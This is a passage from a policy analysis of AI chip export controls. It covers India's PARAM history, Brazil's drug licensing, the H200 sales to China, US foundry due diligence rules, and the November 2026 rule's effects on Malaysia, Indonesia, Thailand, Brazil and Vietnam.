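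The Indian government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) to build a computer in the gigaflops range, meaning about a billion calculations per second. C-DAC's PARAM 8000 linked many cheap processors, called transputers, from the British company Inmos, whereas a Cray used a few very fast custom processors. C-DAC delivered a 64-processor machine in August 1991. A 256-processor version could in theory reach 1 gigaflops but reached only 100 to 200 megaflops on real programs. That speed was roughly the theoretical peak of the Cray India had been allowed to buy, and programmers had to rewrite their software to reach it.

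India Environment Portal's *Fray over Cray* reports that C-DAC had sold 30 PARAM machines, four of them abroad, by the time Cray returned to the Indian market in the mid-1990s. But supporters of the American controls did not see these sales as a defeat. Gary Milhollin, who ran a Washington research group on nuclear proliferation, argued that the policy had been vindicated because India had been forced to build its own machines. In the inequality above, he thought $B$ was very large and $a$ was still small.

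### Whether PARAM moved the American limits

American rules at the time measured computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a forerunner of TPP. In September 1993 the Clinton administration raised its definition of a supercomputer from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS. In October 1995 it sorted countries into tiers, and civilian buyers in India could then get machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without an individual licence. By 2002 the threshold for a high-performance computer was 190,000 MTOPS.

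These dates fit the theory that PARAM forced the United States to relax its export controls. American officials had noticed India's progress by 1992, when the US Office of Naval Research sent someone to a conference in Bangalore to assess what Indian engineers could do. In 1993 the United States also allowed some Indian institutions to buy workstations, under conditions.

General progress in computing fits the dates just as well, though, and explains several things that PARAM does not. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) included the view that better computers of all kinds had made fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete. It was published the same year C-DAC delivered its first PARAM, too early for the Indian machine to have prompted that view.

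The analysis behind the 1995 changes was also about computers in general. According to Georgia Tech, where Seymour Goodman later worked, *Building on the Basics* (1995), his study with Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart, provided much of the basis for those changes. Georgia Tech has some reason to play up its professor's influence, but the rules did follow the study closely. The study examined which computer exports a government could control, and concluded that it could not effectively control some of them. The GAO, the investigative office of the US Congress, later summarised the study as finding that controlling the spread of machines below 7,000 MTOPS, the figure that became the civilian limit for India, would cost too much, work less and less well and damage the credibility of export controls.

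The 1995 rules also put India in the same tier as Pakistan, China and dozens of countries that had built nothing like PARAM. If PARAM had been the reason for the rules, India should have received better treatment than the others in its tier.

PARAM then improved enormously without keeping the controls loose. In 1998 C-DAC launched the PARAM 10000, which Down To Earth ranked as Asia's second-fastest computer, at 100 billion operations per second. The United States was announcing tighter controls on supercomputer sales to countries such as India at about the same time. (India tested nuclear weapons that May, which led to further American sanctions.)

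PARAM came from the same technical change that was undermining the controls. By the 1990s, connecting ordinary processors could deliver supercomputer performance, and the PARAM 10000 used American ones made by Sun Microsystems. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* counts clusters of easily available workstations or personal computers as high-performance computers, alongside traditional supercomputers. When the Department of Commerce released a follow-up study by Goodman and colleagues in 1998, it highlighted the study's finding that the technology was changing at an astounding rate. So general progress probably explains most of the rise in the limits, with pressure from American computer makers explaining some of the rest. PARAM may have contributed slightly by showing officials that a country like India could build its own supercomputer.

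The Indian programme may have had more effect on what sellers offered. When Cray came back to India, it was selling much more advanced machines than the one India had struggled to buy. Indian scientists got better computers, but C-DAC now faced a stronger competitor. C-DAC's director, Vijay Bhatkar, told India Environment Portal that the Americans now wanted not only the market but also to stop an Indian supercomputer industry from developing.

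The same thing could happen with AI chips. If a country builds a decent accelerator, export rules might loosen just enough for Nvidia to take the domestic chipmaker's customers. That would improve the country's access to compute but hurt its chip industry.

### Brazil's HIV medicines

Brazil had more success with substitutes because it was bargaining with companies over prices. A 1996 law gave Brazilians with HIV free treatment, so the government bought a few patented medicines in very large quantities. The most important of its own pharmaceutical laboratories, Farmanguinhos in Rio de Janeiro, already made unpatented HIV drugs and could estimate what the patented ones would cost to produce.

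The health ministry used those estimates in one negotiation after another:

- **March 2001:** Merck cut its prices for efavirenz by 59% and indinavir by about 65%.
- **August 2001:** The health minister, José Serra, said Brazil would issue a compulsory licence for Roche's nelfinavir, allowing local production without Roche's consent. Roche agreed to a 40% cut nine days later.
- **2005:** After another threat, Abbott lowered the price of lopinavir/ritonavir from $1.17 to $0.63 a capsule, or 46%.
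- **May 2007:** Brazil was paying Merck $1.59 for each efavirenz tablet, while Thailand paid $0.65. Merck offered a 30% cut. Brazil rejected it and issued a compulsory licence with a royalty of 1.5%.

After the 2007 licence, Brazil first bought efavirenz from Indian manufacturers at about $0.45 a tablet, 72% less than Merck had been charging. Farmanguinhos did not deliver its own version until early 2009. The public laboratories made the threat believable, but Brazil could carry it out quickly because it could buy from India. If it had needed to wait almost two years for its own factory, with patients to treat in the meantime, its position would have been much weaker.

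The law also favoured Brazil. World Trade Organization rules allow compulsory licences, and the United States withdrew a complaint about Brazil's patent law in June 2001. No equivalent treaty gives a country the right to an accelerator, and a chip is far harder to copy than a drug. A competent laboratory can make an exact copy of efavirenz, but even if Brazil legally overrode Nvidia's patents, it would still need TSMC or a comparable foundry to make the chip and SK Hynix or one of its rivals to supply the memory.

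The price cuts do suggest a more modest use for a domestic AI chip. A government that buys a lot of compute to run Portuguese or Hindi models could use a cheap local processor to negotiate better prices from Nvidia or cloud companies. This would work only for tasks the local chip does reasonably well, and only if the government buys enough to matter to the seller.

### Nvidia's H200 and Huawei's chips

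China has come closest to building a substitute for controlled AI chips. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, in exchange for 25% of the proceeds, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Bureau of Industry and Security put this into effect in January 2026 by introducing case-by-case review for chips with total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200's TPP is about 15,800.

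A company applying for a licence has to meet several conditions:

- Its exports of the product to China and Macau cannot exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. If it has sold a million there, it can send China 500,000.
- The exports must not delay American orders or use foundry capacity needed for them.
- An independent American laboratory must test the chips in the United States before export.
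- The Chinese buyer must screen its customers and keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.

Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries did not benefit. A Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia still faced a presumption of denial for chips that a data centre in China might now get.

People disagree about whether Huawei's chips explain the change. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, had argued that American controls were giving Huawei the Chinese market, and that Huawei would use the income to improve its chips. Huawei's main accelerator of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has a TPP of roughly 12,000, about three quarters of the H200's. Huawei makes up for slower chips by connecting more of them, with 384 in its CloudMatrix system. CloudMatrix has more raw processing power than Nvidia's 72-chip system of the same period but uses about four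 times as much electricity.

Critics of the sales replied that Huawei could make far too few chips to meet Chinese demand, partly because SMIC's production was very inefficient and good memory was scarce. In their view, $a$ was still small and the United States had given up a valuable control for money. Nvidia had also lobbied hard, and the two governments had agreed their trade truce only weeks earlier.

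The text of the rule gives the Huawei explanation little direct support. The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the change by the benefits of American leadership in AI, and its explanation never mentions Chinese chips. The limit of 21,000 TPP is about 75% above the Ascend 910C and just above AMD's MI325X, so the Bureau was not simply releasing what China could already make. But a government that wanted to keep Chinese customers away from Huawei would also offer something better than Huawei's product, so the limit doesn't rule this motive out. Chinese chips were probably one reason among several, and they made Nvidia's argument much stronger.

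The cost of getting even this far is discouraging for a middle-income country. China has spent many years and enormous sums on its chip industry, and SMIC can make Huawei's processors without TSMC. Yet China got only the chance to apply for a chip that Nvidia had already replaced with faster ones.

### What Indian and Malaysian companies can design

India has plenty of chip designers, but most work for foreign companies. India's best-known domestic processors come from C-DAC, the organisation that built PARAM. In December 2025 C-DAC launched DHRUV64, a general-purpose processor with two cores running at 1 gigahertz, which is slower than an ordinary phone's processor. C-DAC has also been developing AUM, a 96-core supercomputer processor based on designs from the British company Arm and intended for TSMC's 5-nanometre process. AUM's target is about 4.6 trillion 64-bit operations per second,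 which gives a TPP of roughly 300 (4.6 × 64).

Malaysia's most advanced announced design is the MARS1000, which the Penang company SkyeChip unveiled in August 2025. It is an "edge" processor, which runs AI models inside devices such as cameras or machines. SkyeChip gave few details of its speed at the launch. Even at 100 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which would be fast for such a chip, its TPP would be only 800. The Malaysian government has also agreed to pay Arm $250 million over ten years for designs and training, hoping that local companies will produce more ambitious chips.

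The table compares these designs with three foreign accelerators. The first is a Google chip from 2015 made on a 28-nanometre process, the most advanced planned for Tata's factory in Gujarat.

| Chip | Process | Approximate TPP | H100s needed to match 100 of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's first Tensor Processing Unit | 28 nm | 740 | 5 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 7 nm class | 12,000 | 76 |
| Nvidia H100 | 4 nm class | 15,800 | 100 |
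| C-DAC AUM (target) | 5 nm | 300 | 2 |
| SkyeChip MARS1000 | 7 nm | Probably below 1,000 | Probably 6 or fewer |
| C-DAC DHRUV64 | Not an AI chip | Below 1 | Less than 0.01 |

This comparison is unfair to AUM and DHRUV64, which C-DAC did not design for AI, and raw speed doesn't measure cost or software. But the gap is much larger than the one between PARAM and the Cray. None of these chips would let a country train a leading model if it lost access to Nvidia's, so they do almost nothing to make an American refusal pointless. The MARS1000 might replace an imported edge processor in a Malaysian factory, but the United States mostly doesn't restrict those.

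### The foundry problem

Inmos sold C-DAC its transputers, and India could assemble the rest of a PARAM itself. But an advanced AI chip needs a foundry, and neither India nor Malaysia has one that can make anything comparable to AUM or the MARS1000. The United States can therefore block a domestically designed chip by regulating the foreign foundry's shipments.

It began doing this in detail after a TSMC-made component turned up inside a Huawei accelerator in 2024. Huawei was on the Entity List, so TSMC could not legally supply it, and suspicion fell on a Chinese chip designer that had placed the order. Until then, foundries had relied heavily on what customers told them about their designs. They could also look for a warning sign, a package with fast memory and more than 50 billion transistors. But the Bureau had found that chips with fewer transistors could exceed its limits, and a customer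 could order modest-looking components and have another company package them into something powerful.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) responded with what lawyers call the foundry due diligence rule. A foundry or packaging company now has to presume that any processor made on a 16/14-nanometre or finer process is a controlled data-centre accelerator. That includes a great many phone, car and camera chips. The original rule gave three ways to overcome the presumption:

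1. The designer is "approved", meaning that American officials have vetted it, or "authorised", which is a temporary status for designers from certain friendly countries.
2. The foundry packages the chip itself and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. An approved packaging company packages the chip and confirms the same thing.

The transistor count is an estimate, made by multiplying the highest density the process allows by the area of each piece of silicon in the package and adding the results. TSMC's 7-nanometre process fits about 90 million transistors into a square millimetre, so a chip could cover about 330 square millimetres before reaching the limit of 30 billion. An edge processor such as the MARS1000 should be far smaller. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

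AUM would have more trouble because it would almost certainly exceed the limit. Amazon's Graviton3, which has 64 cores of a similar Arm design made on the same TSMC process, has about 55 billion transistors, and AUM has 96 cores plus high-bandwidth memory in the package. C-DAC would therefore need approved or authorised status, or its foundry might need a licence, even though AUM's TPP of 300 is far below the 4,800 at which the main controls begin.

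The Bureau's first list of approved designers had 33 names, most of them American and none Indian or Malaysian. The list of 24 approved packaging companies included KESM of Malaysia and HT Micron of Brazil, so the United States was willing to accept their statements about what was inside a chip. This is one of the few cases where a company from a middle-income country has a formal role in carrying out the chip rules.

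In November 2026 the United States closed two of the three routes for designers in some countries. Confirmation by a foundry or an approved packaging company no longer helps if the designer or its ultimate parent is in country groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, or in one of the five countries under the new licence requirement, which include Malaysia (이, 2026, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*). The aim is to stop Chinese companies from setting up shell companies in Southeast Asia to order AI chips in pieces small enough to stay under the limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the change more broadly, as giving the US government oversight of companies in certain countries that use advanced factories elsewhere.

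The rule now treats Indian and Malaysian designers very differently:

| Way to overcome the presumption | Indian designer | Malaysian designer |
|---|---|---|
| Become an approved designer | Can apply | Can apply |
| Use authorised status | Yes, but only temporarily | No |
| Have the foundry confirm the transistor count | Yes | No, since November 2026 |
| Have an approved packaging company confirm it | Yes | No, since November 2026 |

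SkyeChip's small edge processor is therefore presumed to be a data-centre accelerator unless SkyeChip gets approval, and a foundry may need an American licence to send the finished chips to Malaysia. KESM can still vouch for a chip from an Indian designer but not for one from a Malaysian designer. The general exception for chip manufacturing does not solve this problem because, for the most powerful class of chips, the 2025 rule limited it to approved and authorised designers.

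India owes its better treatment to diplomacy, not to its own chips. Authorised status is open to designers from Taiwan and from country groups A:1 and A:5. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S.-India Major Defense Partners* (2018) added India to A:5 in recognition of its defence relationship with the United States and its membership of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate controls on arms and sensitive technology. Washington had kept India waiting for a Cray supercomputer in 1987, and India had since tested more nuclear weapons, but it still got a better position in the export rules by becoming a security partner.

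The advantage will shrink soon. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to apply for approved designer status from 13 April to 31 December 2026. Companies that apply in time can remain authorised for another 180 days while officials decide. After that, an Indian designer without approval will have to stay below the transistor limit, which most Indian startups can do but AUM probably can't.

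It is unclear how strictly the United States will enforce all this. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that a member of the House of Representatives has called on the government to enforce a Biden-era rule on how chipmakers check their customers, which suggests that enforcement had been weak. Foundries may be cautious anyway, because a small Malaysian order is worth far less to TSMC than its good standing with the Bureau.

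Malaysian designers have potential allies. 이 reports concern that the change will hurt Samsung's foundry business and South Korean packaging companies, six of which, including Samsung, are on the approved list. These companies want orders from small designers in Southeast Asia, and their government has more influence in Washington than Malaysia's. Morrison Foerster notes that the comment period on the rule runs until 19 January 2027. A narrow request, such as restoring the packaging route for chips well below 30 billion transistors, would do little harm to US interests if an approved company still had to check each design.

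A government could also avoid the presumption by making chips on older processes at home. Tata's planned 28-nanometre factory would be outside it, and Google's 2015 chip shows that such a process can produce useful chips for running AI models. But matching one H100 would take more than 20 of those Google chips, which were built only to run models, not to train them. The factory would also depend on imported equipment, some of it American.

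For anything more advanced, Malaysian designers need approval from the American committee that keeps the lists. The Bureau of Industry and Security tells that committee to consider the applicant's record, the home country's export controls, and that country's support for international control regimes. SkyeChip's access to a foundry may therefore depend on how well the Malaysian government polices other companies' shipments.

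## Enforcing export controls in return for chips

American officials lose track of most accelerators once the seller has shipped them. The importing country's government can check them at customs, find out who owns the buyer and send inspectors to the data centre. It can offer to do this in return for easier access to chips. Malaysia began requiring permits for re-exports of American AI chips in July 2025, and three months later it promised to follow US export controls. The United States still imposed a licence requirement on Malaysia in November 2026.

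### What each side can offer

In early 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. American officers also need a government's consent to inspect a company on its territory. Exporters can tell Washington what they sold and to whom, but often not where a server is a year later. Local customs officers, company registrars and police could supply much of that information at almost no cost to the United States.

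A government that helped in this way would want licences and predictable decisions in return. A data centre takes years to plan and build, so its operator and lenders need to know the criteria and roughly how long an application will take. The government would also want Washington to consult it before changing the rules.

A small change to the earlier inequality about home-made substitutes shows when such an exchange can work. Let $R$ be what the American side gains from selling chips to a Malaysian company, $B$ the harm to the United States if they end up serving a buyer it wants to exclude, and $q$ the chance of that happening. Selling makes sense for Washington if

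$$R > qB$$

If $R$ is 20 and $B$ is 100, Washington should sell as long as the risk is below 20%. Suppose the risk is 30% without local enforcement and 10% with it. Washington should then sell only if there is local enforcement, and both countries gain from the sale.

Enforcement can also bring the Malaysian company nothing. If the risk was already only 15%, the United States would have sold the chips anyway, so cutting the risk to 10% benefits the United States and gets Malaysia nothing in return. If Malaysia works hard to cut the risk from 60% to 30%, the United States still refuses to sell. Malaysia can't easily tell which case it is in, because $B$ depends on American politics. A scandal that raised $B$ to 250 would lower the acceptable risk to 8%, and enforcement that was good enough a month earlier would no longer be sufficient.

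Threatening to stop enforcing doesn't help much either. It would raise the risk, and the obvious American response would be to refuse more licences.

The Bureau made a limited version of this exchange explicit in October 2022. If a foreign government prevents an American inspection for 60 days, the Bureau can put the company on its Unverified List, which means more paperwork and no licence exceptions. After another 60 days it can move the company to the much stricter Entity List. By December, China's commerce ministry had allowed enough inspections for the Bureau to take about 25 Chinese companies off the Unverified List. Russia had blocked inspections, and the Bureau put nine companies there on the Entity List.

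This is good evidence that a government's cooperation can change how the United States treats particular companies. But the Chinese companies only regained their previous status, and the new controls on chips for China stayed in place.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

The rule came out during a scandal over Nvidia's links with Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company that rents out computing power. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that the United States suspected Nvidia hardware had reached China through Megaspeed and put the company and six affiliates in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand on the Entity List. According to Morrison Foerster, people in Washington expected Congress to question the administration closely about diversion.

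The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.) A foreign trade ministry that had built contacts at the Commerce Department may therefore have been talking to officials who did not write the rule.

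The first part of the rule concerns remote access. The Bureau had advised in 2009 and 2014 that renting out computing power was not an export. The law firm Wiley Rein concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that data centres could therefore serve customers in countries where shipping the chips would have required a licence. Morrison Foerster calls the new rule's claims about the legality of some of those past arrangements contestable.

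An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. Under US export law, an exporter that is aware of a high probability of this also counts as knowing it.

Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s, or four to five of the 72-chip racks that Nvidia introduced in 2024. That is less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single buyer import each year without a licence. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. If an operator rents Chinese customers the equivalent of 500 H100s at one site (7.9 million TPP) and 400 at a linked site (6.3 million), it is over the limit.

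The limit also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive, and the operator itself may then need the licence. Operators already over the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get one. The Bureau of Industry and Security will consider applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what people see on shopping sites and social media.

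The second part requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the Bureau describes as having a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The commerce secretary can add other countries, such as India or Mexico, after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States don't need this licence, as long as the exporter reports the shipments. Amazon can therefore bring accelerators into Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. The exemption also weakens the Malaysian government's position, because the United States can supply the Malaysian market through American companies and get records from the exporters without asking Malaysian officials for anything. The exemption doesn't remove the limit on serving Chinese customers, which applies to data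 centres everywhere.

The Bureau also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It may restrict imports from them, impose new chip licence requirements or lower their status in the export control system. It may also penalise the foreign companies and people involved. The Bureau's summary of the rule does not list rewards for countries that enforce well.

The rule took effect on the day the Bureau published it, with 30 days' grace for some shipments already on the way. The public has until 19 January 2027 to comment, so governments can ask for changes, but their companies are already losing business under the rule.

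Nvidia went further than the rule required. It told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). Dell and Supermicro then told buyers that Nvidia would not release their orders. The halt may last only until the companies work out how to comply. But a government could persuade Washington to approve licences and still have to wait for a supplier anxious to avoid another scandal.

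### What Malaysia offered in 2025

In early July 2025 Bloomberg reported that American officials were drafting a rule to restrict AI chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand. On 14 July Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting, transshipping or transiting high-performance AI chips of American origin needed a permit, with immediate effect.

The ministry used a general clause in the Strategic Trade Act, Malaysia's 2010 law on sensitive goods. The clause requires companies to notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipping an item that is not on Malaysia's control list if they know or suspect it will be misused. The ministry said the measure closed a gap while it considered adding the chips to the list.

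The permit applied to chips leaving Malaysia, so officials could not use it to learn which companies were bringing chips in. It also did not affect a data centre in Johor that kept its chips and rented them to a Chinese company, a practice the United States had not yet restricted.

Malaysia promised more in October 2025, when Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim and President Trump signed a trade agreement in Kuala Lumpur. Malaysia agreed to align with unilateral US export controls and to stop Malaysian companies from filling orders that those controls had blocked. In return, the United States kept its tariff on most Malaysian goods at 19% and exempted some products. China's commerce ministry publicly expressed serious concern about the agreement before Malaysia had done anything to carry it out.

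The legal force of that promise is doubtful. The agreement was to take effect only after both governments had completed their domestic procedures and notified each other. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law Trump had used for the tariffs did not authorise them, which removed much of Malaysia's reason for accepting the deal. The following month Malaysian newspapers quoted the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, as calling the agreement void.

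The best argument that Malaysia's efforts worked is that the restrictions drafted in July 2025 did not appear for another 16 months, during which companies could import a great many chips. The permit may have contributed to this delay, but it was probably not the main cause, since Thailand escaped restrictions for just as long, apparently without introducing a similar permit. The administration may also have held back because it was negotiating trade deals across the region, had just scrapped the AI Diffusion Rule, and faced opposition to new limits from Nvidia.

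### Malaysia's request for importers' names

Malaysia was already cooperating when the new rule arrived. Teoh (2026) reported on 13 November that Malaysia said it was working with Singapore and the US to curb chip smuggling. Teoh also reported that banks had paused about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres.

The trade ministry said the same day that it had never cleared Megaspeed or its Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, and that it was checking with customs whether either had re-exported chips, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026). The statement distanced the ministry from the companies, but it also suggested that a company under American suspicion had been able to operate in Malaysia without the ministry's approval.

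After the Bureau released the rule, Johari asked the US embassy and trade officials to explain the licensing requirements and how they applied to data centres that serve other companies. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that he planned to notify all 117 approved data centre projects once Washington had officially set out what it wanted. Before it had done so, he said that operators should comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Alhadjri and Zain's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (2026) reports that a deputy minister also promised to review chip shipments with help from customs.

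The government later ordered the 117 projects not to do any business with the seven blacklisted firms, including hosting them or leasing them capacity. So within two weeks Malaysia had accepted the rule and begun to enforce part of the American blacklist, with no public offer from Washington in return.

On 1 December Johari told parliament that Malaysian authorities could not enforce the controls because they had no full record of who was buying Nvidia's chips. He had asked the United States for a list of the importers. The News International reports that Malaysia could use the list to track shipments in a public registry and check that nobody was re-exporting the chips to restricted markets.

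The United States should be able to supply much of this. Licence applications name the buyers, and exporters must report shipments that use the exemption for American companies. US law keeps licensing information confidential unless the Commerce Department decides releasing it is in the national interest, and helping a foreign customs service catch diversion would seem to qualify. Nvidia and its customers may object more strongly, especially to a public registry that would show competitors who is buying what.

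The request would also test whether the US government wants Malaysia as a partner or only wants its compliance. If American officials refuse to provide the names, they will find it harder to accuse Malaysia of tolerating evasion. If they provide them, Malaysia could also use the information about its data centres for tax and energy planning.

Malaysia's position is weaker than Johari suggested, though, because the government could collect most of the names itself. It could require import permits for accelerators, or make operators report their hardware and main customers as a condition of approval. Old import records may be of little use because customs codes generally don't separate AI servers from ordinary ones, but with only 117 projects, the government could ask each one directly.

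On the same day, Anwar said that Malaysia would enforce export laws to protect its semiconductor trade with the United States, worth RM233 billion, but would not accept conditions that stopped China or other countries from investing and making chips in Malaysia. Malaysia is willing to check where American chips go, which takes some administration and loses it a few customers. Excluding Chinese companies from its chip industry, which Washington might also want, would do far more damage, and Malaysia could not easily reverse that damage if the United States later changed its policy.

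### Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil

Indonesia first said it was reviewing the possible effects, according to CNA's *US AI chip export curbs* (2026). On 27 November its communications minister, Meutya Hafid, announced a plan to agree a common position across ministries, prevent misuse of data centres and talk to American officials about how licensing would work. Antara News' *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (2026) reports that she played down the damage, noting that licences were still available and the rule did not cover most AI services Indonesians use.

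Hafid urged data centre operators to know who their customers are and what they use the computing power for. Knowing the use would help the United States more than anything Malaysia has offered, because a company's name and address reveal little about whether it is training an advanced model. It would also be much harder, because operators often can't see what customers run on rented machines, and customers pay partly for that privacy. Indonesia has so far only urged operators to find this out, and has not said how it would check that they do.

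The American reply was friendly but vague. Antara News' *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, said on 1 December that only trusted partners would keep their access to American technology. He also said he looked forward to working with Singapore, Indonesia and other countries in the region on secure exports. He was answering reporters' questions, so it would be unfair to expect detailed criteria. But Indonesia had already promised to cooperate on export controls in its July 2025 trade framework with the United States, and it still doesn't know what would make it a trusted partner.

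Thailand's central bank expected the rule to have only a limited impact under certain conditions, according to Thailand Business News' *Bank of Thailand Sees Limited Impact from US AI Chip Curbs* (2026). The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) warned that the licensing exemption could give American cloud companies an advantage over other operators there. Both views could be right, because if Amazon, Google and Microsoft build what Thai and other operators no longer can, total investment might barely fall while Thailand ends up with less domestically owned compute. That should concern a government that wants a say in how the chips are used, even if a finance ministry might not mind.

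Brazil belongs to two international export control groups, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime, and none of the four Southeast Asian countries belongs to either. This gave Brazil the best formal record of the five on controlling sensitive exports, but the United States still named it. Because these groups deal with nuclear and missile technology, membership is weak evidence of whether Brazil can track a server. Nvidia's reported halt did not include Brazil, which suggests that the company was more worried about Southeast Asia than about the list itself.

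Brazil is also better placed to refuse to help enforce export controls. An April 2025 law lets its government retaliate against foreign trade measures. After the United States imposed 50% tariffs on many Brazilian goods that summer, Brazil started the process under that law but concentrated on negotiating. In November the United States dropped the extra tariffs on coffee, beef and some other foods, largely because American shoppers were paying more. Brazil has no similar product that would make a chip licence requirement unpopular in the United States.

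### Where matching controls have brought access

The clearest exchange of enforcement for access in American export law is a licence exception called Implemented Export Controls. The Bureau created it in September 2024, when it introduced new controls on quantum computers, some chipmaking equipment and a few other advanced technologies. If another country puts equivalent controls on one of these items, exporters can send that item there without a licence. The Bureau publishes a table showing which countries qualify for which items.

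A government in this scheme knows in advance what it has to do and what it will get. It also has a reason to keep its controls, since it could lose the exception by dropping them. But the first countries to qualify were rich allies, including Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom. The exception also does not cover AI accelerators, so Malaysia could not use it to get H100s even if it adopted every American chip control.

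Washington mainly wants other producers of chipmaking equipment to stop selling it to China, and a matching law achieves most of that. Malaysia and Thailand don't make accelerators, but Washington wants them to find out who is using imported ones. Publishing a law doesn't show that they are doing this. An exception for chips would need evidence of enforcement, such as the share of shipments that officials had inspected and found where they should be.

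India, a middle-income country, gained a place in country group A:5 in 2018 after a long effort. It had passed a law on sensitive technology in 2005, brought its control list into line with international ones, and joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2016 and the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2017.

India would probably not have got this status through good enforcement alone, because American governments also wanted a strong partner against China. The status also did not exempt India from the AI Diffusion Rule's ceiling.

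The United Arab Emirates, a rich country, obtained far more chips through a package deal. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips if it met strict security and reporting requirements. The Emirates had also promised enormous investments in the United States. The security measures made the deal easier for Washington to defend, but few middle-income countries could afford such investments.

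### Vietnam's attempt to leave a restricted group

Vietnam has spent years asking the United States to remove it from country group D:1, which dates from the Cold War and is based on national security concerns. The United States extended its chip controls to Vietnam in 2023 because Vietnam was in this group. American officials had long wanted Vietnam to have a system for licensing sensitive exports, and in October 2025 the Vietnamese government created one by issuing a decree on strategic trade control.

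The Vietnamese government said in February 2026 that Trump had told To Lam, the Communist Party leader, that he would have Vietnam removed from the restricted groups. Matching controls may explain this, but so may Vietnam's tariff negotiations with the US, its purchases of American aircraft, or Intel's dependence on its plant in Ho Chi Minh City.

A president's promise takes effect only when the Bureau amends its country groups. That amendment now matters more because the November 2026 rule restored the licence requirement for advanced chips going to D:1 countries, according to Morrison Foerster. Even after Vietnam's removal from D:1, the commerce secretary could add it to the new list the next day if officials thought diversion had moved there from Malaysia.

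### Whether to enforce before the United States pays

The table compares what seven countries had done before the November 2026 rule with how the United States has treated them. It includes Singapore as an example of a rich country with a strong customs service.

| Country | Export control effort before the rule | Treatment by the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Permit for re-exports; promise to follow US controls | Licence requirement |
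| Singapore | Criminal charges in a case about server shipments; member of Pax Silica, a US-led supply chain group | Licence requirement |
| Indonesia | Promise to cooperate on export controls | Licence requirement |
| Thailand | No chip permit like Malaysia's | Licence requirement |
| Brazil | Member of two export control groups | Licence requirement |
| Vietnam | New strategic trade decree | In D:1 in 2023; Trump promised removal in 2026 |
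| India | Matching control lists; member of three export control groups | In A:5 since 2018; not named in the rule |

One reading is that enforcing export controls does earn a country access to chips, and Malaysia had not enforced them enough. Johari's own complaint supports this, since a government that doesn't know who imports the chips can't have been monitoring them closely. On this view, the permit only promised enforcement, and the United States reacted to what it believed was happening.

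The other reading is that Malaysia gave away its leverage in advance. Once it had introduced the permit and signed the trade agreement, Washington had no need to offer anything more, and could demand more when its concerns shifted from physical shipments to remote access. Singapore's treatment fits this reading better. Singapore has much better customs administration than Malaysia and had prosecuted people, yet it got the same licence requirement. But Megaspeed is based in Singapore, so American officials may have concluded that even good enforcement there had missed too much.

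The evidence favours a mixture of the two. India's case, and possibly Vietnam's, suggests that matching US controls helps when the United States also wants the country as a partner for other reasons. No country in the table got chip access from enforcement alone. Under the November 2026 rule, a government that stops cooperating now risks import restrictions as well as slower licences. Malaysia is therefore enforcing largely to avoid these penalties, so it has little bargaining power over whether to enforce, though it can still negotiate how.

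Sharing enforcement data is easier to trade than a new law or a trained inspection team because a country can pause it more easily. Withdrawing a law or a team is hard and would look like tolerating evasion. Malaysia could inspect data centres under its own law and give the United States the results each quarter, in return for licence decisions within, say, 60 days for operators that pass. If the United States stopped making those decisions, Malaysia could stop sending the results and continue inspecting.

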